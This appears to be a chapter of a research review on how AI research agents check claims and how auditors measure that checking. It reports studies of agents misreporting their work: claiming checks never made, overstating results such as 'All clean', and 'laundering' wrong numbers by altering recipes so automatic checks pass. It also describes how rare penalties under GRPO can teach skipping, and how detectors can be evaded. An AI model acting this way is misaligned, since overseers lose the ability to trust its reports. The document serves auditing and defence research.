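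MetaResearcher includes a detailed plan for a deceptive training environment. The environment starts from an earlier project's local copy of about 32 million web pages, so the agent can search without paying for each call. Each training task has a simulated date, and important documents exist in several versions. For example, an early version of a scientific paper might report a result, a correction might withdraw it, and a later study might confirm it with caveats. The environment also contains invented articles that imitate respected journals, groups of credible experts who contradict each other, and accurate articles with a single false paragraph. This last type seems particularly useful, because an agent can't detect the error by judging the source as a whole.

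Yu and colleagues have so far only proposed a design, with planned experiments and projected learning curves but no results. They aim to improve agents' resistance to misinformation and outdated claims by 20%. They acknowledge that unfairly deceptive pages could make agents too sceptical of legitimate information.

### Training an agent to judge what it finds

An agent also has to judge its search results well, or extra searches won't help. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) looked at how an existing agent answered 2,000 questions about images, such as how long the bird in a photograph incubates its eggs. The agent searched unnecessarily in over 30% of cases and failed to search when it needed to in over 10%. Nearly 45% of the results it retrieved were irrelevant. Even when it used a suitable query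 and received relevant evidence, it answered wrongly more than 28% of the time.

Sathish and colleagues train the agent to mark each search result as useful or not and give a short reason. During training, GPT-5 marks the same results with access to the correct answer. The agent's reward is higher when its marks agree with GPT-5's and when it proposes several different queries before each search. These factors multiply the accuracy reward, so good marks add nothing if the answer is wrong. After training, the agent works without GPT-5, which saves the expense of running a second model. Sathish and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy and tool efficiency from only 5,000 training examples.

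One factor in this reward is poorly suited to checking. Before training, the starting model answers each question once without tools. If the answer is right, any later attempt at that question that uses search loses 90% of its accuracy reward. A single lucky guess can therefore cause a question to be labeled as needing no search, and the label stays fixed while the model changes. When Tang and colleagues similarly set their own estimate before training and kept it fixed, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%.

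The agent could also learn a one-sided idea of usefulness from the marks. GPT-5 marks a result as useful if it helps someone reach the correct answer, so a page that refutes a popular wrong answer may not qualify, even though it could be what a misled agent needs. ToE, another method, has an explicit step for finding counter-evidence. With this step, the medical agent would respond to the 40 mg figure by searching for a newer dose limit or a warning instead of more pages that give the same figure. An agent that searches for objections will also find some to true claims, so it needs to learn when an objection is weak.

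### Whether the skill carries over

No one can train an agent on every kind of claim it will meet, so a learned policy is most valuable if it works on new tasks. AllocBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier, gives a reason to doubt that it will, because a model that had learned to allocate its effort well in an abstract task failed to do so when writing scripts. It had apparently learned how to do that one task rather than a general habit of putting effort where it matters.

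Other results are more encouraging, although the new tasks were closer to the old ones. LightSearcher still made fewer searches on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, with competitive accuracy. Reinforced Hesitation produced a similar trade-off between errors and abstentions on a medical test the model hadn't seen. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents on questions with short answers and then had them write research reports. With CaRR, the larger model scored 42.0 on a report-writing benchmark, compared with 39.3 after training for accuracy alone and 37.5 before reinforcement learning. But that benchmark graded qualities such as insight and readability, so the result doesn't show that the agent checked its claims better.

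Good results on trivia are therefore weak evidence that a medical agent will check claims well. A builder should hold back a few kinds of claim from training, such as drug interactions, and test the agent on those. They should also give it the same claim at low and high stakes and see whether it checks more when the stakes are high. If it doesn't, fixed rules can require checks on the most dangerous claims, much as an enforced stopping rule helped agents that kept searching a useless source. The builder has to count the checks in the agent's tool records, because the agent's own report of what it checked may be false.

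## Auditing how an agent spent its checks

In an audit, someone other than the agent later examines which claims the agent checked and whether it checked them well enough. The simplest audit, which would only grade the final answer as right or wrong, would reveal very little about the checking. Suppose 5% of retrieved doses are wrong, and a careful agent corrects 80% of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones. In 1,000 briefings with one dose each, it would give 10 wrong doses, compared with 50 for an agent that never checked. If each agent wrote half of all briefings, 49% of the right doses would come from the agent that never checked, and 17% of the wrong ones from the careful agent.

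An auditor therefore has to examine the run itself. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,790 runs by research agents on hard search questions. Models flagged passages that seemed faulty, and experts reviewed them. A passage counted as an error if the agent committed to a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count. Errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, but also in 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. The experts could see the correct answer as they worked, which may have made them harsher on the failed runs.

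In one run, an agent was asked for the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A subagent reported a match, although the record contained no searches by that subagent, and some of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the match and reported that it had independently verified every condition. The title was correct, which may be why many of the models that audited the run found no errors in it.

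An agent can also break the rules and still succeed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral violated procedure in 27–78% of the successes it examined.

Wrong answers don't always come from carelessness either. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. One verifying agent noted that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The other 27 runs contained no such evidence. In 13 runs, the error began before the work did, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task.

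A text search showed that 26 of 58 runs by one system ended when a content filter blocked the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers of these failures had blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25.

### The record an auditor needs

The table shows a record for the dose in the medical briefing. A program outside the agent should write as much of that record as possible.

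| What to record | Example | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and its use | 40 mg a day, in the dosing advice | Agent |
| Source | Hospital page, with a dated copy | Program |
| Doubt | 5% chance that it is wrong | Agent, before checking |
| Stakes | 1,000, because nobody reviews the prescription | Agent, before checking |
| Checks | Opened the current official label | Program |
| Result | The label gives 20 mg | Program saves the page, agent interprets it |
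| Reason for stopping | The label is the authority on dose limits | Agent |

The agent has to record its estimates before it checks. Otherwise it could skip a claim and later describe the stakes as low. The reason for stopping also matters. An agent may stop after one attempt because it found the label, couldn't open it or ran out of budget, and each case needs a different remedy.

The record should also follow the claim through the run. Wang, Feng and colleagues built an auditing system, DRIFT, that lists where each claim entered, where it first affected the work and which later steps relied on it. It then rates the support for the claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. An auditor can use this list to ignore guesses that the agent later dropped. This saves a lot of reading, because only 2.9% of the passages where agents were searching contained errors, compared with 60.5% of those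 where they were choosing between candidates. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, DRIFT raised F1 for finding faulty passages from 21.9 to 54.9, but it located the earliest error in only 24.1% of runs.

An auditor needs a rule for what counts as a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) has one for coding agents. A check counts only if the agent gathers outside evidence about its work after producing it, for example by running a test or inspecting the finished file. A statement that the work "looks correct" doesn't count. By the same rule, the search that found the 40 mg figure isn't a check of it, but opening the label afterwards is.

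The agent's description of a check may also differ from what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. The paper proposes capturing tool calls independently and comparing them with the agent's account, which exposes invented and unreported calls. The comparison can't establish whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. An auditor could test a stated reason for stopping by rerunning the task with that reason removed, for instance with a larger budget if the agent said its budget had run out.

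Even an accurate log of events doesn't establish what supports a conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and pointed out that a false stored note can cause an action without supporting it. They also found that few works reported protecting logs against tampering. A builder should at least keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

### Measuring a checking policy

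With these records, an auditor can assess the agent's checking policy as a whole. A claim is decisive if its being false would change the answer or action. In the medical briefing, the dose is decisive but the founding year isn't. Two useful measures are the share of decisive claims the agent left unchecked and the share of its effort that went to claims that could not have changed the outcome.

An auditor needs to read these two measures together. Suppose a briefing has 20 decisive claims, and the agent checks 17 of them but spends 12 of its 40 minutes on company history. It leaves 15% of the decisive claims unchecked and wastes 30% of its effort. An agent that checked only the dose would waste nothing but leave 95% of the decisive claims unchecked.

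To measure how stakes affect an agent's effort, an auditor can give it the same question and pages twice, once for a curious reader and once for a doctor about to prescribe, and compare. The auditor should also reword the question without changing the stakes, since Moon found in experiments that an irrelevant line could affect a model far more than the stated threshold did. A larger response to stakes isn't always better, because effort should stay low at any stakes if no available check can settle the claim.

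The most complete measure compares the value of the agent's checks, $V$, with that of the best set it could have run on the same budget, $V^*$:

$$\text{share of value lost} = \frac{V^* - V}{V^*}$$

In the earlier ten-minute example, the agent achieved a value of 13 out of a possible 35, so it lost 63% of the available value.

The result depends on whose estimates go into the formula. If the auditor used the agent's own estimates, an agent that underrated every danger could get a perfect score. But using facts that emerged later would be unfair. If one of 100 equally plausible claims turns out to be false, an agent with ten checks had only a 10% chance of catching it, however sensibly it chose. The auditor should therefore make independent estimates from what the agent could have known at the time. Nakayashiki's redirected check, by contrast, was a measure that used hindsight.

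### Planting known errors

An auditor rarely knows every false claim in a real run, so it helps to plant some. The basic method is to change one fact in a set of documents, keep an unchanged copy as a control, and run the agent on both versions. The altered versions give the agent's detection rate, and the controls give its false-alarm rate.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses this method to test verifiers, which are programs that check records of agents' actions. In one kind of test, the altered record shows an error where a tool call originally succeeded. In another, a service fails, but the question is only whether the agent attempted the action. The correct verdict is still yes, so a verifier that counts every failure against the agent gets these cases wrong. Refusing to give a verdict counts as a mistake on both altered records and controls, so a verifier can't improve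 its score by answering only the easy cases.

The control documents should resemble the false ones, so an agent can't pass by distrusting every summary. For one of its tests, *DRNOISE* used true reports in six styles, including news briefs and analyst notes, each from a different invented outlet.

An auditor also has to look at what the agent did with the error. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted wrong numbers in draft papers, each linked to a recipe for recomputing it, and recorded whether an agent working on the drafts corrected, deleted, left or "laundered" each number. Laundering means keeping the wrong number and changing the recipe so that the automatic check passes. A medical agent would do something similar if it kept the 40 mg figure and replaced the link to the current label with a link to an old page.

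Detection rates vary widely with the kind of error. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in structured evidence for research claims. A fixed program caught all of them, while a model acting as a judge caught 61.8%, or 57.7% when it could use a calculator. Neither the program nor the judges wrongly flagged any of the 19 valid controls. Nineteen controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a verifier that flags 15% of valid cases would still pass all 19 nearly 5% of the time.

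Omissions seem especially hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in papers, and all the systems it tested struggled with omissions, such as a measure that researchers collected but never reported. The study warns that its planted errors may differ from real ones, and that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. It suggests estimating this from the detection rates. If reviewers catch only 10% of some kind of error, one could assume there are ten times as many as they found.

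This works only if there are no false alarms. If a check flags a share $\varphi$ of all claims, then $\varphi = pd + (1-p)f$, so the share of false claims is

$$p = \frac{\varphi - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and the check catches 10% of false claims and flags 2% of true ones. It will raise about 21 flags. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 210 false claims, while the formula gives the correct 10. Even the formula is unreliable with such a weak check, because five extra flags by chance would raise its estimate to more than 70.

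Researchers can also plant errors to test whether an auditing tool helps people. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study with 25 planted errors per paper and eight participants, half of whom could use an audit agent. With only four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could account for much of any difference between the groups.

### When agents misreport their own checks

The best evidence on how often agents misdescribe their work comes from coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

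They also studied 339 such claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In 235, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin by itself, with a simulated client, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent cut a code checker's output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean", though that line showed only that the checker had run.

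A log of tool calls can show that a check took place, but an auditor also has to ask whether the check could support the claim the agent based on it. For example, a medical agent might truthfully report that it opened the official label, but the label might be last year's edition.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Roughly a fifth of the claims in the sample were unfaithful, and about 91% of the detector's flags were right. If only 2% of the claims were unfaithful, fewer than half of its flags would be right, for the same reason that most of the flags in HALLMARK would be wrong on an ordinary reference list.

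In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results to the agents' files and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files as something else, such as a standard deviation that the paper reported as an average. The other six had no source. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but mislabeled in the paper.

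Searching the files for a matching number therefore misses most of these errors, and it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. A medical agent could make the same mistake by finding "40 mg" on the official label and treating it as confirmation of the daily limit, when it is the strength of one tablet.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It wrongly certified seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of them. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Annotators could also trace most of the numbers that the program didn't certify, so an auditor should treat those as unresolved rather than false.

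These rates may not apply to agents that do research on the web. The coding sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the papers reported computational experiments. Both kinds of work leave files and test results that can settle what happened, while a web search often leaves no such definite evidence. An agent could easily make the same mistake with web pages, relying on a real check that doesn't support the claim, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

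Agents also misreport checks outside coding. In a quarter of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original fault was a fabrication, in some cases a claim to have performed a check that the agent never made. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that had not taken the snapshot it needed to read the reservation page but said it could see the page. It then created two calendar entries that listed the flights as confirmed.

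*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that an agent's confident claims of success also systematically mislead models acting as judges. But the judge in the flight study could generally recognise an unfinished task from the agent's tool calls. It therefore seems sensible to have an auditing model judge the tool record before it sees the agent's closing statement.

### How many claims to inspect

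An audit of only the most prominent claims can miss problems elsewhere. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the official judge applied only about 2.4 criteria per paper on the origin of numbers. It rated papers by Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could certify only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. They hypothesize that Opus may have reported its headline numbers more carefully than the rest.

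Random sampling avoids this problem. If a share $u$ of decisive claims went unchecked, the chance that $n$ random inspections find at least one is

$$1-(1-u)^n$$

With 5% unchecked, 59 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Decisive claims left unchecked | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
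| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The formula assumes a large pool, such as all the decisive claims in a year of briefings. If a single report has 100 decisive claims and five went unchecked, 45 inspections are enough. The formula also assumes that the auditor always recognises an unchecked claim. An auditor who recognises only 80% of them needs 74 inspections instead of 59.

An auditor who inspects 59 decisive claims and finds none unchecked can be fairly confident that the agent left fewer than 5% of such claims unchecked, but it may still have skipped some. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points would take around 460 inspections.

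A random sample is also no more likely to include an unchecked dose than any other decisive claim. Suppose a pool contains 10 doses with stakes of 1,000 and 90 other claims with stakes of 10, and the agent failed to check one of the doses. An auditor who inspects 20 claims at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If the auditor instead makes 20 draws, picking each claim with probability proportional to its stakes, the chance is 85%, even though some draws may repeat a claim.

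Doses make up a far larger share of such a sample than of the pool, so the auditor can't apply the sample's raw failure rate to the whole pool. The auditor should instead divide each result by that claim's chance of selection, so that claims less likely to be selected count for more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this and estimated the overall share of misattributed numbers at 81%, compared with 89% in their sample. The auditor should also rate each claim's stakes independently of the agent and give every claim some chance of selection. Otherwise an agent could avoid inspection by rating a dangerous claim as trivial.

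### Penalties for skipped checks

Audits can also discourage an agent from skipping checks in the first place. Suppose skipping a check saves $c$, an audit happens with probability $a$, and an agent caught skipping pays a penalty $F$. Skipping doesn't pay if

$$aF > c$$

If a check costs $c = 1$ and the auditor inspects a share $a = 2\%$ of claims, the penalty $F$ must exceed 50 to deter the agent from skipping checks. The penalty must be larger if the auditor makes mistakes. If the auditor catches a share $r$ of the skipped checks it inspects and wrongly penalises a share $w$ of the proper ones, the condition becomes $a(r-w)F > c$. With $r$ at 80% and $w$ at 5%, the penalty must exceed about 67.

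This reasoning comes from economics. In 1968 Gary Becker analysed the trade-off between the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment. In 1979 Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one side must pay to verify what the other reports, a problem economists call costly state verification. Both analyses assume someone who can foresee the penalty and wants to avoid it.

A deployed model may not fit that description. Its weights usually stay fixed, so a penalty after the audit has no effect on it. A builder could state the penalty in the prompt, but models responded poorly to stated penalties in the experiments described earlier. The condition fits the company that runs the agent better, since the company saves money when the agent skips checks and can lose money if an auditor finds out.

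During training, a penalty does change the model, but rare penalties can fail even if they satisfy the condition. Suppose running a check lowers the reward by 1, the trainer audits 2% of attempts, and being caught skipping lowers the reward by 100. Skipping then loses 2 on average, more than the 1 lost by checking. Now suppose GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, compares eight equally accurate attempts, four that ran the check and four that skipped it. In 92% of such groups, the trainer audits none of the skippers, so each skipper scores +1 and each checker −1. If the trainer catches one, that attempt scores only about −2.6, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the penalty has made very large. The other three skippers still score slightly above the checkers. Over many groups, skipping averages about +0.9, so the model learns to skip.

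Without the division, skipping would average −0.5 and the model would learn to check. A simpler solution is to have a program examine the tool record of every training attempt. That makes $a$ equal to 1, so if the program is reliable, the penalty only needs to be slightly larger than the reward lost by checking. People could then review a sample of the harder cases, where the agent ran a check that may not have been good enough.

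Heavy penalties can also teach a model to hide what it did. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They cite a model that was trained to simulate an agent's environment and learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate.

### Limiting false alarms during a run

Some audits happen while the agent is still working. A verifier might score each step, and an operator might stop the run if a score looks bad. But every step adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten steps each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of good runs would trigger at least one.

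Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a way to limit false alarms over the whole run. Their method is related to Wald's test, which the section on stopping described. After step $t$, it compares how likely the scores so far, $S_1, \dots, S_t$, would be in an unsuccessful run and in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{P(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{unsuccessful})}{P(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{successful})}$$

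If these probabilities were known exactly, the operator could stop a run whenever $M_t$ reached $1/\alpha$ and would stop at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, no matter how many steps they took. For a limit of 5%, the threshold would be 20.

In practice, the probabilities have to come from past runs with known outcomes. E-valuator uses some of these runs to train a simple model that estimates $M_t$. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and the model gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are 4 to 1 for the current run and 4 to 6 for past runs. Dividing the first by the second gives an $M_t$ of 6.

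Because this is only an estimate, E-valuator doesn't rely on the threshold of 20. It takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest $M_t$ that each one reached, and sets a threshold that few of them exceeded. The operator chooses the limit $\alpha$ and the chance $\delta$ that the threshold will fail to keep to it. The number of successful runs needed is at least

$$\frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

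With both at 5%, this comes to 59, as in the sampling example. The calculation is the same because the set must have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5% of successful runs that look most like failures. With fewer runs, E-valuator never raises an alarm.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one set, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, it caught 78% of unsuccessful runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% but wrongly stopped 60%. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent with E-valuator kept 86% of its original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens, so stopping early reduced accuracy and token use by similar proportions. A limit of 40% would be far too high for most medical work, and a lower limit would catch fewer failures.

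The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past ones. It can fail if the agent, the verifier or the mix of questions changes, and HALLMARK found that one model's false-alarm rate doubled within months even though the model's name hadn't changed. The limit is also an average over all successful runs, so E-valuator could stop 2% of successful runs about company history and 30% of those about doses and still meet a 5% limit, if runs about doses were rare enough. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures E-valuator misses, which depends on how informative the verifier's scores are.

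In these tests, a run was successful if its final answer was correct, so E-valuator would not be meant to stop the agent that guessed its way to the right essay title. To audit checking with this method, someone would have to label past runs by whether the agent had adequately checked its decisive claims. At the 5% settings, they would need at least 59 adequately checked runs to set the threshold, and more runs, both adequately and inadequately checked, to train the model.
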